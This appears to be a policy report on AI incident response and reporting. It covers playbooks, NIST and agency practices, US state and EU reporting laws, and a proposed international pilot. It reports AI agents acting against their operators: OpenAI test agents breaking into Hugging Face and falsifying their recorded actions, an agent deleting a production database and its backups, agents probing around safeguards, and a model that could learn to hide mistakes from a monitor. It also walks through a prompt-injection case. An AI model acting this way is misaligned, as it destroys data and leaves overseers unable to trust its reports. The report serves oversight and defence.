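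The playbook is weakest on recovery. It ends once analysts have cleaned the memory and recorded the incident, with no steps for finding other misdirected parcels, warning the care home or checking whether the same questions could plant the note again. CoSAI's general workflow does include repeating the attack, restoring the service in phases and informing users. Rowan should copy those steps into the playbook, because people under pressure tend to follow the document they have open.

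CoSAI based its playbooks on CACAO, an OASIS format that lets companies exchange playbooks and lets security software run them. For now, the memory playbook works only as a checklist for people. It contains no commands for a machine to execute, and it uses a kind of step that is missing from the framework's own list of CACAO steps.

All six sample playbooks deal with attacks. CoSAI also counts biased decisions, harmful output and drift (a loss of accuracy as real-world data change) as AI incidents. It tells companies to keep playbooks for bias and drift but supplies none. A team facing something like GPT-4o's flattery would get a list of signals to watch, including user feedback, but little advice on what to do next.

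CoSAI makes developers responsible for the model's robustness and deployers responsible for detecting incidents in their own applications. As a deployer, Rowan therefore has to detect incidents caused by flaws in the model, even though it can't fix them.

### What NIST's workshop found

On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes several ways ordinary procedures fall short.

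Monitoring can miss what happens inside the AI system. At Rowan, the attacker logged in to a real account, the agent used an authorised booking tool, and a courier collected a parcel. Every entry in the ordinary security logs would look normal. Participants wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of the intermediate steps between a request and an action. A deployer can collect these only if the developer supplies them. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what led to its answer, so investigators still need the record of actions.

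The records that exist are often scattered. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*, a NIST study published in March 2026 found fragmented logs and no widely accepted standards for monitoring tools. The model's developer might store Rowan's conversations, while a database company stores its agent's notes and Rowan's own server stores its bookings. CoSAI recommends attaching the same identifier to a request in all these places so that an investigator can reconstruct the sequence.

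Isolating one machine may not stop an agent. A SOC can cut an infected laptop off from the network, but an agent may hold access to email, payments and files on several outside services. Participants discussed containing an agent by restricting what it is authorised to do. Rowan, for example, could let its agent keep answering questions but withdraw its permission to change addresses or book couriers. This would hurt customers far less than a shutdown. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, says in its incident guide that a team that can't control a system or see why it acted may suspend the whole system unnecessarily.

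Failures are also hard to reproduce, so investigators have to work from what the company saved at the time. They may need help from several suppliers, so participants also asked for contracts that state who must report an incident and what each vendor does.

### One guide in two parts

NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its guide to incident response. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has set no deadlines for either. It also plans to look at its guidance on log management and to form a standing group where practitioners can compare experiences.

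The split follows the limits of the existing guide. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, told the workshop that the guide is for cybersecurity incidents, in which AI can be the attacker's target, a tool for deceiving people, or a decoy used by defenders. Part A can build on that work and on guides like CoSAI's.

Part B has much less to build on. NIST's workshop slides list sycophancy and encouraging delusions or self-harm among the examples of malfunction, so the GPT-4o case would belong in Part B. But the slides describe the scope as harm "particularly to national security and public safety". A narrow reading could leave out a chatbot that gives individual patients a dangerous dose, even if it does so in many hospitals. NIST should include such cases, since no other general guide tells a company who should assess the harm or when to withdraw a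 model.

Having two separate parts could also cause trouble at the start of an incident. When Rowan's staff first notice that parcels are going to the wrong address, they don't know whether somebody attacked the agent, which would fall under Part A, or the agent invented the address, which would fall under Part B. Both parts should therefore open with the same steps: saving the records, stopping further deliveries and warning the customer. Staff can choose the right part once they know the cause.

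### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for a narrower problem, agents that take unintended actions during training and evaluation. Their title refers to "super intelligence", the government's new term for the systems it previously called AI. In ordinary use, the term means a machine far more capable than people. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that an executive order of 29 September told agencies to use the new term, or SI, in official communications. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives the legal definition, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, and so would cover a spam filter. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing models, is now called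 CAISSI.

The agencies wrote the document for training and evaluation, and TechRadar quotes them as saying it "may also apply to deployers". According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face fit that description.

The central term is "control incident", which National Law Review defines as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls and measures can be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the task or ensure human oversight. A near miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

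An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, shows why the word "implicit" matters. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May 2026 an AI agent came across mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone, so one could argue that it broke no explicit limit. The incident should still count, because a company that lets an agent delete files doesn't expect it to destroy the only copies of its data.

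A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, which is a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident is defined by its source, which is the AI system. An incident can be both, as at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were the source and another company's servers were the target. A control incident can also involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include moving physical equipment without permission, making unauthorised payments and contacting outsiders. The false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police would be an example of contacting outsiders.

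### Why prompt injection falls outside

The agencies call an action "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. An agent that obeys hidden text in an email is following an instruction, even though the operator did not give it. The same applies to a model acting on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody deliberately built in to respond to a trigger. Rowan's misdirected parcel would not be a control incident, because the attacker told the agent where to send it. If the agent had changed the address against Rowan's rules without anyone directing it to, that could be one.

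Engineers have to investigate prompt injections and uninstructed actions differently, so it helps to keep them separate. After a prompt injection, they have to find out how the attacker's text reached the agent and close that route. When the model takes an uninstructed action, they have to find out why it did something nobody wanted, which may be because of its training. Combining the two in one collection of cases would also make it harder to tell whether models were becoming more likely to act on their own.

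The distinction is much less useful during an incident. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises a sponsored article in which an expert at BeyondTrust, an identity security company, makes this objection. At first, investigators usually have an account, its permissions and a list of actions, but don't know why the agent acted. In CoSAI's own example of a "rogue" agent, the agent closes a curtain when a user says thanks, and the description doesn't rule out a hidden instruction to do so.

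Companies should respond to an incident before classifying it, and should say how confident they are in the classification. Some will be tempted to blame an unknown attacker, because that sounds better than saying their agent acted by itself. Some incidents will involve both. If hidden text told an agent to forward one file, and the agent then deleted the logs without being told to, the deletion could arguably count as a separate control incident.

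### Preserving and reconstructing evidence

Under the ten practices, developers should preserve enough to reconstruct what an agent did, in what order and with what stated reasoning. For a model in training, this can include the weights, checkpoints (intermediate saved versions) and the environment the agent was working in. Logs should have reliable timestamps and be hard to tamper with, and agents should have no access to them.

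The practices also cover actions that a safeguard rejected. Investigators need to see these to judge whether an agent made a single mistake or kept searching for a way round its limits. For example, the successful actions may show only that the agent opened one file, when it had first tried to open forty others.

A deployer of a hosted model can follow only some of this advice, because other organisations hold much of the evidence.

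| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, system prompt and exact answers | What the agent was told and how it replied | The deployer, the developer or both |
| Model version, weights and checkpoints | Whether that version tends to repeat the failure | The developer |
| Tool calls, including rejected ones | What the agent did and tried to do | Whoever runs the software around the model |
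| Logs of the systems the agent reached | Whether the agent's own record is accurate | The owner of each system |

The last row gives the best check on the others, because an agent can't easily change records that another organisation's server creates. TechRadar advises companies to treat an agent's account of its own actions as a claim to check against those logs.

The agencies want people to verify the important facts and models from a different family to cross-check the analysis. By that standard, the outside investigators at OpenAI should have used another developer's model as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, although the other model might have refused to read attack commands. Under the practices, developers should also examine similar agents, because a fault in one may be present in all of them.

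Keeping all this takes planning. Lebanon24 reports that BeyondTrust found coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 requests from people. At that rate, 90 days of logs would contain about 4.1 million commands. Nearly all will be harmless, but nobody can tell in advance which ones an investigator will need. CoSAI recommends that companies decide what to keep, and for how long, when they design a system.

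Participants in NIST's workshop also raised the conflict with privacy. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the new practices with their deletion schedules before an incident. It also notes that the agencies do not mention legal privilege, the right to keep lawyers' advice confidential. It suggests having lawyers direct some investigations to protect that privilege, but this could conflict with the agencies' advice to share timelines and transcripts with victims. A reasonable compromise would be to share the factual record and keep only the lawyers' analysis confidential.

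### Restarting the agent

To contain an incident, the practices call for stopping the affected agents automatically, pausing similar ones, revoking the credentials they used and removing any hidden way back in.

The operator then has to show that the system is safe to restart. It rebuilds the system from verified copies of the model, software and settings, and repairs or reports any flaws the agent exploited. It also tests the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown controls, all of which must work before the restart. Someone records the decision and the remaining risk, which senior leaders must find acceptable.

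One of the most useful tests is to replay the incident. Engineers feed the agent's recorded actions into the new controls and see whether the controls would have stopped them. This works even when nobody can reproduce the failure, because the model doesn't have to misbehave again. But a replay tests only the route the agent took, and OpenAI's agents soon found a new one after the company rebuilt its shared server in July 2026. Engineers should also test variations and keep watching closely after the restart.

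Recovering from an incident during training takes extra care, and the agencies call this "training-safe recovery". Suppose a monitor catches a model hiding its mistakes, and the developer responds by penalising every run that the monitor flags. The model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to hide mistakes in ways the monitor misses. Alerts would fall in both cases. The agencies therefore ask developers to choose a repair that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

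Rowan can't retrain a model it rents, but it can replay the attacker's questions against the cleaned agent and check that a changed address now needs a person's approval. It should repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model.

### Telling the people affected

Developers should notify every organisation whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent used those systems only to reach another target. In the Hugging Face case, this would include the owners of the outside services whose accounts the agents used. The developer should also give the victim's responders a timeline and transcripts. With these, Hugging Face could have learned much earlier why the agents had accessed its systems and what they had taken.

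The practices extend the sharing of lessons to the whole supply chain, including companies that run tests for the developer and those that supply its computers. One example is the lesson from Anthropic's misunderstanding with its testing partner. After making any reports the law requires, developers can voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA. The agencies want these reports to explain what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it broke into. They also want developers to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

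### Victims and identity systems

TechRadar argues that the document leaves victims exposed. It counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates the true number at more than 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of the victims named in the article was training or testing an agent at the time, so the document's main advice was not written for them. A victim that follows the document exactly can expect a warning and a timeline, but little help with finding the intruder or cleaning up.

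His second complaint concerns identity systems, which decide what each account may do. A deployed agent usually acts through such an account. When it reads a mailbox, for example, it presents a token, a kind of digital pass, and the identity system can record its use. The practices list the model, the software around it, the machine and the network as layers to monitor, but not identity. This omission is serious for deployers because, if a supplier runs the agent, the deployer may be unable to see any of those four layers, and its own identity logs may be the only independent evidence it has.

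The BeyondTrust expert takes nearly the opposite view and considers identity the strongest part of the guide, although the agencies rarely use the word. Limiting an agent's access and revoking its credentials are both identity measures. The two views are compatible, since the guide covers the control of identities reasonably well but neglects their use as evidence. Both men work for security companies, but their point about evidence applies whichever product a company buys.

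An organisation also cannot revoke every credential it exposes. OpenCode, which offers a hosted service for coding agents, told some users in October 2026 that it had exposed their keys for outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Lebanon24 reports that this affected 1.4 per cent of users and that some found unauthorised charges, in one case $1,700 in a single night. Such a key can be cancelled only through the provider that issued it, and the account holder may not know that it has leaked. The practices tell an organisation to revoke the credentials it controls, which leaves the victims to get the rest cancelled. Every company that uses agents should therefore keep a list of each agent's owner, model and keys, and of who can cancel those keys.

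Some guidance for deployers already exists. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes advice that the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued on 30 April 2026 for agents in critical infrastructure and defence. The advice recommends introducing agents gradually, monitoring them rigorously and making somebody accountable for them. In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper on agents' identities and permissions. David Soto, head of security at the cybersecurity company Trellix, nevertheless told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting".

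Operators of critical infrastructure also need a backup for their AI systems, as O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023. If a water company uses an AI agent to adjust its pumps, the playbook should name the person or program that takes over when somebody stops the agent, and staff should practise the handover.

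## Legal duties to report, and who receives the report

The ten practices of October 2026 let a developer decide whether to report an incident to the government. California and the European Union already require some reports by law, and New York and Illinois will from the start of 2027. These laws mainly cover the companies that train the most powerful models, and most of the duties begin only after somebody has suffered serious harm.

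### What the laws require

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agent has broken out of its limits. The state and European rules differ most in their deadlines. In the table, "frontier models" are the most powerful models, which the state laws identify largely by the computing power used to train them.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
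|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| What they report | "Critical safety incidents" | Essentially the same | "Serious incidents" |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state agency | The European Commission's AI Office |
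| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Independent investigation | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Illinois' SB 315 has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's law and essentially the same definition. California's definition covers four situations:

- Somebody steals or alters a model's weights, and this leads to harm such as death or injury.
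- A catastrophe occurs, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

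Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out.

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for developers who sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

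### The Hugging Face breach under each law

California officials said the Hugging Face breach had not reached the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). Their conclusion is understandable, because the breach injured nobody and is not known to have caused close to a billion dollars of damage. The strongest case for a mandatory report comes under the rule on deception, because OpenAI's agents exchanged messages they were not supposed to send and falsified some of their recorded actions in a test designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But officials could have decided that this did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the law provides no way to measure that increase in risk.

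OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether the company had to, since the breach arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The AI Office considered OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. EU law does not require the developer to bring in outside investigators, but a report can lead to further questions from the AI Office.

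Stricter deadlines would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI told the company on 20 July, the same day it made the connection. Counted from that day, the deadline would have been 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the European code and 4 August under California's law.

The Australian Medicare case is a better argument for a deadline. OpenAI reported its test agent's access to the Medicare portal 84 days after the event. Fischer and Presta write that the company waited a month after discovering the access and then emailed a general public inbox, which means that roughly seven or eight weeks passed before discovery. OpenAI later apologised for waiting to complete its own investigation before sharing preliminary findings. A 72-hour deadline would have removed most of that month's delay, but the American definitions would probably not have covered an intrusion that hurt nobody.

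### Harm that builds up slowly

The laws are weakest when a released model malfunctions without an attacker. Suppose a chatbot recommends the same dangerous dose in 60 hospitals, injuring one patient in each. The threshold of more than 50 people in California's SB 53 applies to a single incident, and the law does not specify whether these injuries count as one incident or 60. Gomez and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has a working procedure for combining related cases.

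Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank has to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. The bank also has thresholds that its staff can measure, such as whether an incident affects more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients, or lasts more than 24 hours. The AI Act's wording, "serious harm to a person's health", is harder to apply because a developer can rarely see what happened to a user after the conversation ended.

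Some harm has no clear beginning, such as the possible signs of psychosis or mania that OpenAI found in 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users. If the company had to report every such case, it would be reporting constantly, but if it reported none, regulators would never learn that the problem had got worse. Gomez and colleagues suggest a method from banking, where a firm expects some fraud but must act when losses exceed a set tolerance.

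For ChatGPT, a regulator might set the tolerance at 0.08 per cent. An update that raised the rate to 0.09 per cent would then require a report. With 800 million weekly users, that rise would mean about 160,000 more people showing these signs. This rule could have caught an update like GPT-4o's of April 2025 if OpenAI had been measuring distress continuously. Developers would also have to agree on what to count. OpenAI tracks signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential", which only partly overlaps with these.

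### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI's brief of September 2026, by Zaheed Kara, argues that the public learned of the summer's incidents mainly through voluntary disclosures, independent researchers and government testers, although several jurisdictions already required reports. It makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and a developer's internal use of its models.
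3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to repair failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The fourth would have helped Hugging Face identify OpenAI's agents sooner. The third would fill the most obvious gap in the European rules. A legal duty could also cover the developer's own response, which METR and Redwood had no mandate to examine.

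Near misses would be the hardest to regulate because there are so many of them. A law would need a threshold based on how serious the harm could have been.

All seven recommendations still depend heavily on developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of their memo on New York's law, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reporting should extend to everyone in the supply chain of a deployed model. Under RAISE, whether a company must report depends on the money and computing power used to train its model. Matias and Zhang would also consider how independently an agent acts, where it is deployed and which tools it can use. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

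Larch, the invented wholesaler whose agent used an old password to enter a supplier's order system, would have no duty to report the incident under RAISE because it did not train a frontier model. If the agent ran on a downloaded model, the model's developer would have no record of the incident, and Larch would be the only company that knew what happened.

The main objection is that reporting would burden small businesses, many of which could not tell a model's fault from their own mistake. Matias and Zhang want states to make reporting cheaper, and they warn that RAISE gives some companies an incentive to avoid it. They also want standards for incident reports, which will otherwise be unreliable. A short compulsory notice for serious unauthorised actions, with most technical questions optional, would be a small burden for a company like Larch.

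### The federal reporting process

The White House's Super Intelligence Force began work on reporting within a week of its creation on 4 October 2026. Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its models had submitted visa applications during a test. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the force described disclosure and repair as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The force named no penalty or means of enforcement in its statement.

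Later in the month the force formally adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). According to Hoefer, the force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the force's warning to developers: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

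On 17 October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, described mandatory reporting as still under consideration. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president. If that period began on 4 October, the deadline would be in early February 2027. The "obligation" announced the week before therefore seems to have been political pressure with no law behind it.

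By November the administration was also offering protection, but accounts differ on who would receive it. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes a request that regulators not punish companies whose defences were overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. Shorouk News, an Egyptian outlet relaying Bloomberg, describes limits on liability for 12 months, meant to get AI companies to report serious incidents. A hospital attacked by an agent could speak more freely under either version, but the agent's developer would benefit only from the second.

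At the latest meeting, on 3 December, the force and the six companies that signed September's White House accord agreed on dates for other safety measures. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company should hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aim to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January. CNA's report gives no date for an incident-reporting process.

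Congress could create a firmer duty by passing the proposed FRONTIER Act. The act would require incident reports and independent audits and override state law in three areas, according to the LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*. Michael has argued that the government needs its own framework to build public confidence. Otherwise, he said, "535 legislators" might write a law that could kill the industry (The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws that apply*).

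### When a report becomes evidence

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. Suppose Larch's engineers had warned in August that its agent could read old passwords, and a manager had postponed the fix. Other companies would learn more from that detail than from the rest of the report, because they could check whether they had neglected a similar warning. It would also be the supplier's best evidence that Larch had been careless, so Larch's lawyers would probably delete it.

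A report to the Super Intelligence Force would carry an additional risk of enforcement against the company. One of the force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. The force's main contact at the Justice Department is a new task force that organises criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A prosecutor would still have to show that the company had broken a law. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking statute requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself.

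Confidentiality is the simplest remedy. SB 53 already exempts developers' incident reports from California's public records law, but the exemption may not stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy. Confidentiality also prevents other companies from learning from the reports. The receiving office could publish the cause and the fix without names, although anonymity would be as hard to provide as under SAFE.

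A limit on use would go further and stop anyone using the report against its author. IAPS's 2024 paper *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggested safe harbours from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI would only test safe harbours at first. But safe harbours may deprive a victim of the clearest account of what went wrong. The protection should therefore cover the report but not the facts in it, so that Larch's supplier could still obtain the original logs and question the engineers. Larch would then gain less from reporting, but it could not use a report to hide evidence.

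Some proposals would keep the recipient separate from the regulator, as aviation does with NASA and the FAA. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats the choice between a regulatory and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design decisions, and CSET proposed an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. The disadvantage of separation is a slower response. If an agent is still attacking hospitals, the report has to reach someone with the power to stop it.

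Splitting the report in two would address much of this conflict. Within days, the company would send the regulator and the victim a short notice of what happened and which systems were affected, which could be used against the company in lawsuits. Later it would send a separate body a full analysis of the causes, which nobody could use against it in court. Companies would be tempted to leave embarrassing facts out of the notice, so IAPS's penalties for misreporting should apply to both documents.

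### Incidents that cross borders

On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He was speaking at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, hosted by the leaders of Finland and Norway. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, the participants would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. A wider framework could follow if the pilot succeeded.

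Wong noted that most information about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also encounter serious failures. He wanted the pilot to include near misses that existing laws do not cover. This makes the pilot more relevant to released models than the American practices for training and evaluation. But it would be voluntary, and if the countries where the main developers are based stayed out, the others could compare what their hospitals and banks had seen but might not learn the cause.

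A pilot would also need a rule for deciding which incidents to report to other countries. Gomez and colleagues designed one with eight criteria and three possible results: escalate, when countries need to coordinate their response; alert, when they only need information or support; and discard. They tried it on ten cases, including the GTG-1002 hacking campaign, which they classified as "escalate". All the answers below except the third are reconstructions.

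| Criterion | Answer for GTG-1002 |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Yes, Claude did much of the hacking |
| 2. Is the incident within scope? | Yes, nothing excludes it |
| 3. Did a model help with weapons of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Yes, according to Gomez and colleagues |
| 4. Does it share a cause with other incidents? | Yes, one group used the same method on many targets |
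| 5. Was the harm severe or catastrophic? | Unclear, because the full damage is not public |
| 6. Does containing it require several countries? | Probably, since the targets were in several countries |
| 7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others? | Possibly, since nobody can recall stolen secrets |
| 8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness elsewhere? | Possibly, since the same deception might work on other models |

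Meeting the third criterion is enough to escalate immediately, just as one case of smallpox obliges a country to notify the World Health Organization. But it is hard to argue that this campaign met it, because the campaign did not involve such weapons or leaked weights, and Anthropic kept enough control of Claude to ban the hackers' accounts. If the criterion is not met, escalation depends on the fifth and sixth criteria together, and the result could be only an alert. The rule needs a clearer condition for large cyberattacks.

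The severity scale has a similar problem. Gomez and colleagues escalated a case about psychological harm from chatbots, although they acknowledge it did not reach the "severe" level in any category of harm. Their judgement seems to have decided the result. They also designed the rule they were testing, so people from several governments should try it on the same cases and see whether they agree.

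National CERTs could relay the messages. They already receive reports from foreign teams, find the affected organisation in their own country and warn others that may be at risk. Many belong to FIRST and could use its traffic light labels. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have been more likely to reach the right person quickly through Australia's national cyber security centre than through a general inbox.

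CERTs would need help with incidents that are not about computer security. For example, a report that a chatbot is worsening users' delusions should go to a health authority. The pilot's list of categories could name the right office in each country for each type of incident, and the CERT could forward the report there.
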